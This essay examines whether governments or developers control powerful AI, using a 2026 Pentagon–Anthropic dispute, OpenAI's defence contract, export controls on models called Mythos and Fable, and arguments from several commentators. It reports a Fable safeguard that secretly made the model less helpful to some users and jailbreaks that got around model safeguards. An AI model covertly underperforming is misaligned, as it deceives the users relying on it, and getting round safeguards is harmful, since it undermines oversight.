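# Whether states or developers will determine how powerful AI is used

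## Who has a say over how a powerful AI system is used?

A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A company that trains AI models and decides how to offer them is called a developer. Governments buy these models for office work, intelligence analysis, cyber operations and war, and they also write and enforce the laws that developers must follow. Usually a government wants what the developer is willing to sell, so the question of who is in charge doesn't come up. It comes up when a government wants a use that the developer forbids, or wants to stop a use that the developer allows.

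Some writers expect the state to prevail in such a conflict because it can compel companies to obey. Others expect developers' choices to matter a great deal, because developers build, train and run the systems and because law limits what a state may do to them. A real conflict of this kind arose in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic publicly disagreed over two military uses of Claude, Anthropic's model, that the company refused to allow.

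### Where the decisions fall

Deployment means making a trained model available for use, including deciding who gets access and on what terms. Several parties can affect what a deployed model does, and they act at different times.

Training is the earliest point at which anyone can control how a model is used. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin in one of the lawsuits that grew out of the dispute, describes how Anthropic controls the public version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect and stop harmful activity in real time, and makes users agree to a usage policy. A model keeps the refusals it learned in training wherever it runs, and by default the developer alone decides what it is trained to refuse.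 This control is imprecise, since models sometimes respond in ways that conflict with their developers' goals. A large customer can also ask for a model that behaves differently. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a line of models for national-security users that had different safeguards from the civilian models and could analyse documents marked Top Secret.

The developer also chooses its customers, unless the law requires otherwise. Cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to chief executive Dario Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). But much access comes through other companies. American defence and intelligence agencies first got Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analytics contractor. Software firms build one another's products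 into their own so freely that an end user may not know which applications rely on Anthropic, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

A usage restriction is a contract term or policy by which a developer forbids certain uses of its model. The developer drafts the restrictions, but a customer with enough money or leverage can negotiate them. Anthropic's addendum for government users, for example, dropped some of the limits that apply to civilians. The Pentagon prefers an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Under that clause, legislators, judges and, from day to day, the government's own lawyers decide which uses are off limits. Neither kind of term physically prevents anyone from misusing a model, but a restriction gives the developer grounds to object or withdraw.

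Whoever runs the computers that host a model can monitor and block requests to it, so a developer has this control when the model runs on its own servers. In the Pentagon's classified systems, other contractors hosted Claude on air-gapped clouds, which have no connection to outside networks. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, testified that the company could not access, alter or shut down the model there. A developer in that position depends on what it trained into the model beforehand and on the customer keeping its word. Monitoring has limits outside classified networks too. In *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said she did not really understand how Anthropic would detect mass surveillance if most of the country's licence-plate readers, or the products of its largest data brokers,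 ran on Anthropic's model.

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on who hosts it. A developer that runs the model itself can cut off a customer's access. If it has given a copy to a contractor, it can end the contract and stop sending newer versions, but the old version will keep working. The customer can stop using the model at any time if it has a replacement.

### Authority, compulsion and choice

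A state or a company can "determine" how people use a model in the sense that the law gives it the decision. The Pentagon has legal authority over its own purchases. Lin wrote for the District Court that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could drop Claude and look for a vendor without such restrictions. Anthropic has the authority to decline a contract, unless a statute takes that authority away.

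The power to compel is the ability to make another party comply against its will, through a court order, a penalty or the threat of ruin. Governments have far more of this power than companies do, and they sometimes have it where they lack authority, because a threat can force compliance before any judge rules on it. A supplier whose product has no substitute has a weaker form of this power.

People can also have a say through practical choice, by deciding what the system actually does on a given day. That may be the engineer who trained the model to refuse a request, the contractor who hosts it, or the officer who types the request. None of them needs to have any say over policy. The Pentagon dispute is a useful case largely because authority, compulsion and practical choice repeatedly ended up with different parties.

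### The contract and the two exceptions

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Google and xAI received contracts of the same size, a month after a similar award to OpenAI. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, by then. Anthropic's policy for government users contained broad restrictions that would have ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon does not appear to have objected. While those restrictions were in force, the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

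The objection arose in the autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human involvement.

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its positions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough to power them. He wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but it had not accepted. That objection can stop applying as the technology improves. On surveillance, Anthropic raised the practical concern that Claude might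 collect more information than its users intended and so break civil-liberties laws by accident. But Amodei also objected in principle. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a picture of any person's life. He argued that if this is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up. Better engineering would strengthen this objection.

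The Pentagon's position hardened on 9 January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He told the acquisition office to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and wrote that the military must use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful operations. He judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of "imperfect alignment". He also asked for the newest models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. That deadline made the military more dependent on the developers whose terms he was rejecting, because it needed them to keep delivering new models.

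In early January 2026, US forces used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir, in a raid on Venezuela that captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and one of its main negotiators, later said that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the use of its model in the raid. He said that finding out how far the military relied on Anthropic came as a shock and led to the Pentagon's break with the company (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had raised any concern about the raid or had discussed it with Palantir beyond routine operating conversations. In court, Michael attributed the question to an unnamed Anthropic executive. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use.

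Michael's other reasons concerned future military operations. He traced the quarrel over autonomy to a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defence system, and to the military's plans to give swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles more independence to keep up with China. He said, in remarks that The Republic carried, that he needed "a reliable, steady partner" for that. He also recalled a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. Anthropic answered that it had never sought a role in operations and had offered contract language disclaiming one. Both accounts could be true, because a commander may take what a company considers flexibility to mean waiting for the company's approval.

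In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Michael said that law and Pentagon policy already barred the two uses Anthropic feared. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said. One reply is that the Pentagon would then have given up nothing by promising this in writing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy institute, also doubted that the two uses were already barred. He told Hendrix that the Pentagon had never banned itself from developing fully autonomous weapons and had only required senior leaders to review them before deciding whether to approve them. On surveillance, he said that the data sets brokers sell to the military mix Americans' records with everyone else's, so any model that analyses a whole set is analysing Americans.

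Michael replied that the military had to prepare for what China was doing and would never promise a company in writing that the military could not defend itself. He also said that one private company could not control the US government's rules. By his account, he had no plans that spring to do either of the forbidden things. He wanted the government to be free to change its own rules later without asking a supplier, while Anthropic wanted two of those rules to hold even if the government changed its mind.

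### From ultimatum to removal order

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He brought his deputy, two under secretaries, his spokesman and his top lawyer. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions. He gave Anthropic until the evening of Friday, 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A supply-chain risk designation is an official finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier's products from its systems and contracts. The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence.

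Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated his company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. But the Pentagon's complaint was that it depended on a supplier it did not trust, and on that view both could be true. A defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now" (*Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, 2026). Claude was then the only model used for the military's most sensitive work. A source told Axios that it also appeared to be ahead of its rivals in offensive cyber operations, among other military applications.

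The Pentagon sent what it called its best and final offer on the night of 25 February, according to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer for military use*. Michael said the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans and its own existing policies on autonomous weapons, and had invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. Anthropic replied that the new wording came with legal language that would let the military disregard the safeguards at will. The next day Amodei wrote publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He said the Pentagon was entitled to choose another contractor, and that if it did, Anthropic would help with the handover to avoid disrupting military operations.

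On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using it six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Neither man cited a statute, and both presented the matter as a question of whether elected leaders or technology executives command the armed forces.

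The following week, on 4 March, Anthropic received two formal letters, dated the day before, that designated it under two different laws. No government had done this to an American company before. The Pentagon announced on 5 March that the designation took effect immediately, as Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. (Lin dated this memorandum 5 March; journalists who obtained it dated it 6 March.) Davies included systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and told contractors to stop using the products on defence work, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only Davies could grant exemptions.

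Michael's written case for the designation mixed technical fears with complaints about Anthropic's behaviour. He warned that Anthropic could poison the model's training data or let the model degrade, leaving the Pentagon to run a black box under a hostile party's control. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and turned hostile in the press, and when its leaders questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Ramasamy's testimony about the air-gapped systems is a good answer to the fear of tampering after delivery, and Michael did not dispute it. But it does not address the worry that a model trained to refuse certain things might refuse at a bad moment, because an air gap does not remove behaviour that comes from training.

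The designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote on 5 March that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers could continue as before. At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer conceded that the post's ban on all business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, several agencies had dropped Claude, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. Much of the pressure therefore came from a statement with no legal force. Anthropic sued, and the courts have so far split. Lin struck down one designation, and a month later, in September, an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds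 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### What OpenAI accepted

On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI reached an agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The next day it published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI listed three red lines, including the two over which Anthropic had just lost its business: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit".

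The contract wording is looser than the red lines. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The contract also bars it from "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with a list of existing laws and orders. On their own, these clauses mostly restate the government's existing obligations, which are weaker than they sound if Toh is right about the weapons policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. If the Pentagon reads it the same way, this is a real concession, because it limits the freedom to change the rules that Michael had wanted to keep.

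Many people were unconvinced. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounted that observers guessed OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker or even ineffective, because Hegseth had refused to give Anthropic these two points. On 2 March OpenAI announced additions stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon understood this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially bought personal data, the gap Amodei had pointed to. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made these changes after widespread criticism, but The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages that week only raised more questions. Because the ban is limited to intentional or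 deliberate surveillance, it does not obviously cover the practice Toh had described, in which the military collects Americans' data while watching legitimate targets abroad.

OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic would not sign, but it relied more on controlling how its models are hosted than on contract wording. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software, which it can update, and keeps security-cleared engineers and researchers involved. It refused to install models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as drones, and argued that fully autonomous weapons would require this. Anthropic had relied on contract terms while others hosted its model, and it could not see how the model was used.

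It is hard to judge from outside whether that is the stronger position. Duffy pointed out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI can only enforce the contract by walking away if the government breaks it, and that Anthropic had assumed it was free to do the same. This understates the hosting arrangement a little, because a company that runs its own filters can block a request without ending the contract. But the agreement's real test would come the first time a filter blocked something the Pentagon considers lawful, because that would look a lot like the veto Hegseth said no company would have.

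### Claude in the meantime

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours of the posts of 27 February, and the American military used Claude in the attack. Two sources confirmed this to CBS News and said the use was continuing (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*). The military mainly used Claude to summarise intelligence reports, find patterns in them and bring up relevant details faster than an analyst could. It also used the Maven Smart System, which has Claude built in and searches satellite images, drone feeds and other data for people and objects of interest. The Pentagon was reportedly using AI tools of this kind to generate and rank hundreds of recommended targets, according to the Brennan Center. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with a human still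 in the loop.

None of this breached Trump's order, which allowed for a phase-out, but it shows how little an order can change on the day it is signed. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported during the war that Davies allowed for exemptions beyond the deadline for critical work "where no viable alternative exists". On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to other models, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Anthropic had promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the change took and the government permitted.

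Hegseth's six-month deadline would have expired on 27 August, but Davies's March memorandum moved it to 2 September. A nearly identical memorandum in April moved it to 29 September and dropped the description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk, Breaking Defense found. In September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials were close to finishing the move and had begun to deploy rival models tuned for military use. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributed the delay to the large number of systems that contained Claude.

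The Pentagon therefore went on using Claude for about seven months after Hegseth called Anthropic a danger to national security. Being hard to replace kept Claude in use through a war, but it did not get Anthropic the two exceptions. The Pentagon never got Anthropic to sign the clause, and it never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. It got another leading developer to accept "all lawful purposes" the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, and eventually it could do without Claude.

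When a government and the developer of a very capable AI system want different things from it, the predictive question is whose decision will determine what the system does. The normative question is which of them, if either, has the right to decide.

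## Why do some expect the state to prevail?

Ben Thompson, who analyzes the strategy of technology companies, made the best-known recent argument that the government will win. He published it in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* in March 2026, just after Hegseth's post and the start of the bombing of Iran. Thompson shared Anthropic's worry about surveillance and thought Hegseth's post went beyond the law. He examined what a government does when a private company is building something that could one day rival its armed forces and wants the last word on how people use it.

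### From North Korea to Anthropic

Thompson began by calling international law fake. Treaties exist, but nobody can enforce them against a powerful state, so what a state may do depends on what others can stop it from doing. The United States could bomb Iran but cannot do the same to North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons.

He then turned one of Amodei's comparisons against him. In January Amodei had said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson asked what would follow if Amodei meant this literally. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, he wrote, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

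1. Rules bind only where someone can enforce them.
2. Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, limit what even a very strong state is free to do.
3. AI may become a capability of that kind.
4. A developer that keeps the final say over such a capability is an independent power.
5. No state tolerates an independent power of that kind under its own jurisdiction.

Thompson concluded that the government would destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepted a subordinate position and left decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president. In an interview on TBPN, an online technology talk show, he said that he was predicting this rather than endorsing it, and that by "intolerable" he had meant intolerable to people with power.

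### What each step has to establish

All five steps are at least partly factual claims, so evidence can count against them. Thompson's contrast between Iran and North Korea is enough to support the point about nuclear weapons, which is the safest of the five, but the others need more care.

Thompson sometimes put the claim about enforcement very broadly. He said on TBPN that he ultimately pays his taxes because otherwise someone with guns would come to his house. But his argument needs only the narrower claim that nobody can hold a government to the law when it believes its own power is at stake. This is less plausible within a country than between countries, because a country has courts that officials usually obey. Critics who think Thompson underrates the law begin with this difference.

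The claim that AI may come to matter as much as nuclear weapons is a forecast. Thompson granted that the models of March 2026 obviously did not rival the US military. But his argument only requires officials to believe that AI has reached that level or soon will. That belief is easier to achieve than the capability itself, but less stable, because officials can change their minds quickly.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, described one such change in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the president, suggested that Anthropic was raising a false alarm. A few weeks later he said an OpenAI model was about as capable and praised OpenAI for releasing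 it widely. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing of new models. The order expressly ruled out reading it as a licensing requirement.

Around 12 June, the government imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. Export controls require a government licence before a technology goes abroad or to a foreign national. Anthropic could not check which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Between April and June, the government's view of the technology had changed much more than the technology itself. Officials who can move that fast may react to a danger that does not exist or overlook a real one.

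The claim that a developer with the final say is an independent power is harder to establish. Writing a restriction into a contract does not give a company command of an army. To have independent power, the company would have to be able to enforce its decision after the sale, and its customer would have to lack another supplier. Anthropic was weak on both counts in its dispute with the Pentagon. It had no access to the copies of Claude on the air-gapped systems, and the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours, although replacing Claude took until the autumn.

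Thompson found better support in June, in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. Anthropic had released Fable with a safeguard that would secretly make the model less effective at helping people develop rival language models, which the company estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After users objected, it switched to openly passing such requests to an older model. Thompson took the episode as proof that Anthropic was able and willing to alter its models secretly to get the policies it preferred. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic has this ability, and the Pentagon had named this kind of hidden interference as a reason for the designation. But it is weaker evidence of the company's independence, because customer complaints made it back down within days.

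The last step, that no state tolerates such a power, is broader than necessary, because Thompson's argument requires only that the American government have the will to act at the time. But his conclusion that a developer must submit or face destruction also depends on there being no stable arrangement in between. His own comments on OpenAI suggest otherwise. As he understood its agreement, the Pentagon would be bound only by the law, while OpenAI remained free to stop its models from doing domestic surveillance. He compared this to both sides agreeing to a contest over jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and said it was probably a good place to end up. A developer allowed to compete with the government in this way has neither fully submitted nor been destroyed.

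The either-or conclusion is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Without it, Thompson's prediction is that a developer that insists on ultimate control over a decisive capability should expect the state to try to take that control. This is still a strong claim, but it leaves room for bargaining.

### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted state control two years earlier. In "IV. The Project", part of *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he wrote that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Like Thompson, he described his main claim as a prediction, not a recommendation, but he also argued at length that the project was the only sane option. He called it "an insane proposition" that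 the government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to neglect AI until something frightened it, and then to move very quickly, as it did in the early months of Covid. In late February 2020 almost nobody in authority took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress was appropriating trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb effort followed the same pattern more slowly. After Einstein's letter to the president in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. With AI, Aschenbrenner thought, the government might act after a model helped novices make biological weapons, for example, or after officials discovered that Chinese spies had got into the leading laboratories.

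Aschenbrenner did not think the state had to nationalise AI companies or their projects, meaning take ownership of them, though he considered it possible. He thought it more likely that the government would deal with AI developers as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud companies. The developers would agree to merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Steering companies through contracts, orders and oversight, without owning them, is often called "soft nationalisation". Aschenbrenner pointed out that this would still give private companies a larger role than they have ever had in nuclear weapons, where they make components but may never possess a finished bomb.

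In Thompson's account the government acts against a rival, while in Aschenbrenner's it steps in because the companies cannot manage alone. Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could protect its models from the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and thought this was almost enough by itself to require a government project. He also wanted an established chain of command, rather than a chief executive or a nonprofit board, to control what he expected to be the most powerful weapon in the world. On this account, the state can take charge without a fight because the developers need its help.

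The idea had official support before the Pentagon dispute began. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The same paper describes all the leading American laboratories as almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. As of September 2026, the leading developers were still separate companies competing for customers, though the period covered by Aschenbrenner's forecast has not ended. The merger now looks like the least likely part of that forecast, since the government spent much of 2026 trying to push one of the leading developers out of defence work.

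### Control without a project

The state could also take control more quietly. A forecast from March 2025 begins with a couple of officials visiting each leading developer and asking to be kept informed about its progress towards AGI. They say the request is unofficial and that they hope it stays that way, because nobody wants Congress or the president involved. The company cooperates because the laws on exporting military technology are so broad that challenging the officials in court would be foolish. As AGI seems to get closer, the officials ask for more, until they have partial or complete control. If a crisis makes existing law look inadequate, the government quickly passes new laws.

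This version requires much less of the state than the other two. Officials need only a legal threat that they rarely have to carry out, and don't have to destroy a company or run a research programme. Nationalisation, on this view, would be too clumsy, especially if time is short. The forecast is also less certain, as it leaves open whether governments would act early enough to stop AGI from spreading to many developers, and whether it would be good if they did. Its legal argument had little support in 2025, because nobody had tried using export law to stop an American company from offering a model to the public.

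The government's use of export controls against Fable and Mythos tested the forecast, and the result was consistent with it. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the order, saying that the jailbreak that alarmed officials had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It nevertheless complied at once and sent senior staff to Washington. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement less than three weeks later. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in return to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models.

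Later requests were less formal. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages, with access approved customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing models in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

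Ball had already concluded in June that developers of the most advanced models needed the government's approval in practice, whatever the executive order said. If he is right, the government got something close to a licensing system without a licensing law. This is the strongest evidence from 2026 for expecting the state to prevail, but it concerns only the release of models and access to them. The government did not take over a model's training or get a developer to give up its usage restrictions in any of these episodes. What power developers keep depends largely on this difference between controlling access to models and controlling how they are trained and used.

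### Punishing one company and courting its rivals

In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) largely agreed with Thompson that a technology this powerful could justify government intervention. But he found little evidence that this was why the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic.

Wiblin asked what officials would do if they had just become convinced that companies were building something as dangerous as private nuclear weapons. They would presumably worry about the whole industry and want rules to keep incompetent people from building such things and to keep the designs from leaking to China. They would take a bill to Congress and try not to alienate the researchers whose help they needed. Instead, the Pentagon punished the company that had done the most to work with it and warn it of this danger, while offering OpenAI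 and xAI looser terms. If officials feared that a private company might gain enough military power to rival the government, a friendlier contract with a different company would not reduce that danger.

On Thompson's account, the government does not object to a powerful company as long as it accepts a subordinate role, so it makes sense to punish the company that refuses and reward the ones that agree. He said on TBPN that the aim was to hurt Anthropic, because a company that would not be subservient would not be allowed to build a power base. This explains fairly well why the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently, but it doesn't explain the terms OpenAI got. OpenAI kept its models on servers where it could run and update its own filters, and Wiblin noted that the government accepted the same conditions for ending the contract that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic.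 Officials afraid of independent power should have cared more about those arrangements than about getting the words "all lawful purposes" into a contract.

Thompson's June essay suggests another reply to Wiblin's objection, although he was addressing a different complaint, that Mythos was not powerful enough to justify an export control. Thompson argued that if Mythos was not powerful enough, the next model or the one after that would be, particularly now that models increasingly help to build their successors. Here, that would mean that the Pentagon may have had petty motives in March, but a more capable model will eventually give any government a serious one.

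This reply defends the prediction, but it means the Pentagon dispute can no longer be used as evidence for it. The prediction also has no deadline, so if a year passes without a decisive clash, its supporters can always say it is too early. Evidence against it would require a developer with a plainly more powerful model to refuse the government something important, and the government to tolerate the refusal.

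Since Wiblin recorded his objection in March, the government has behaved more as he said a frightened government would. In September the White House asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers because it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Officials worried about what a model can do would plausibly make such a request, and it is hard to explain as a grudge against one company.

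The export control is more ambiguous. Ball, who was generally sympathetic to the administration, wrote that many people in Washington took the release of Mythos, so soon after the Pentagon's designation, to mean that a private company was developing a weapon as a move against the government. Thompson had predicted nearly the same reaction. But Ball also called Anthropic a political enemy of the administration, partly by its own choice, and said that officials had judged the jailbreak hastily and with little technical context. Fear of the technology and dislike of the company could both have led to the order, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

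### A bomb or an industrial revolution

Thompson and Aschenbrenner both rely on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has interviewed both Amodei and Aschenbrenner, rejected it in March 2026 in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He argued that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, which transformed the whole economy and had thousands of uses. Industrialisation also led to terrible weapons, including chemical weapons, aerial bombing and the nuclear bomb. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses, not by giving governments the right to requisition any factory or destroy any manufacturer that refused their terms.

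Aschenbrenner had addressed this point in 2024, predicting that the state would keep the military uses of AI and that companies would pursue the rest once the most dangerous period was over. He cited nuclear technology, which private companies went on to use in power stations, and Boeing, which developed long-range bombers with the military before using the technology in the 707 airliner. Today Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government but civilian jets to anyone.

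The comparison with Boeing depends on being able to separate the weapon from the civilian product, which is difficult with AI models. Fable was built on Mythos, with a layer of safeguards that made it fit for the public. When Amazon found a way around some of them, the government's order led to every customer losing both models. Patel wants governments to ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and leave the general technology alone. But a government that does not trust the safeguards may decide that it can prevent those uses only by stopping the model. Stopping a model that has many ordinary uses disrupts those too, which gives the government a reason to settle quickly that it would not have with a bomb.

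Thompson sees important differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Inspectors can track fissile material and spot an enrichment plant, he said on TBPN, but a trained model is software. The American government also built the bomb and controlled it from the start, whereas private companies built today's AI. Thompson thinks the economics made this unavoidable. He compared AI companies to Intel in its early years, when Bob Noyce decided to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it, because government orders were too small to cover the cost of development. AI companies face the same problem on a far larger scale. By Thompson's estimate, they spend nearly a trillion dollars a year on equipment, while government contracts are worth single-digit billions, so they can only survive by selling to everyone. The state is therefore a minor customer that cannot easily build its own alternative,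 but Thompson's answer is that it can also use force.

Patel's other objection is that there are several suppliers. A government can hardly claim that it must override one company's property rights to get a vital capability when it could sign a voluntary contract with one of half a dozen competitors, as the Pentagon roughly did when it turned to OpenAI. This undermines Thompson's reason for expecting coercion, because no single refusal denies the state the capability. But for the same reason, a refusal does little to prevent the use. Patel acknowledged that even if the three leading companies all refused to help with mass surveillance, others would be able to train equally good models within about a year, and one of them would be willing. Competition among developers therefore helps the government get a use it wants, but makes it harder for the government to prevent one, because it has to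 reach every developer that could supply the capability.

Patel agreed that if only one entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead looked insurmountable, it would not be acceptable for that entity to be a private company. He called this the crux of his disagreement with people who think AI is too powerful to leave in private hands, since he expects many companies to compete at every layer of the supply chain. If one developer did pull far ahead, his comparison with industrialisation would still hold, but it would be much less reassuring, because industrialisation was never confined to a single manufacturer.

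It is less clear that the state would then win in the way Thompson describes. A commanding lead would give the government its strongest motive to take control, but it would also make losing the developer most damaging, since destroying the company might hand the lead to China. The government would therefore have more reason to absorb the developer than to ruin it, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's project than to Thompson's threat. It might also become so dependent on the company that the company partly controlled it. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist quoted in New Savanna's *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026), saw one path from the June clash to "nationalization in all but name" and another to a de facto corporate takeover of the government, or at least to the two becoming too entangled for either to let the other fail.

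People disagree about whether anyone will pull that far ahead, and Thompson's own writing supports both answers. He observed in June that cheaper open models, mostly Chinese, quickly copy what the leading companies spend billions to develop, which should keep any lead short. But he also said that models increasingly help to build their successors, which could let the leader speed up. Aschenbrenner expected only two or three leading developers, because computing was expensive and companies had stopped publishing their methods.

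The length of the lead matters as much as the number of companies. Patel estimates that others can catch up within about a year, but that is reassuring only if nothing decisive happens in that year, and Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of months could decide a war. Both could be right, in which case, even in a market with many suppliers, one developer would sometimes have a capability for a few months that no government could get elsewhere.

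## What can a government order a developer to do?

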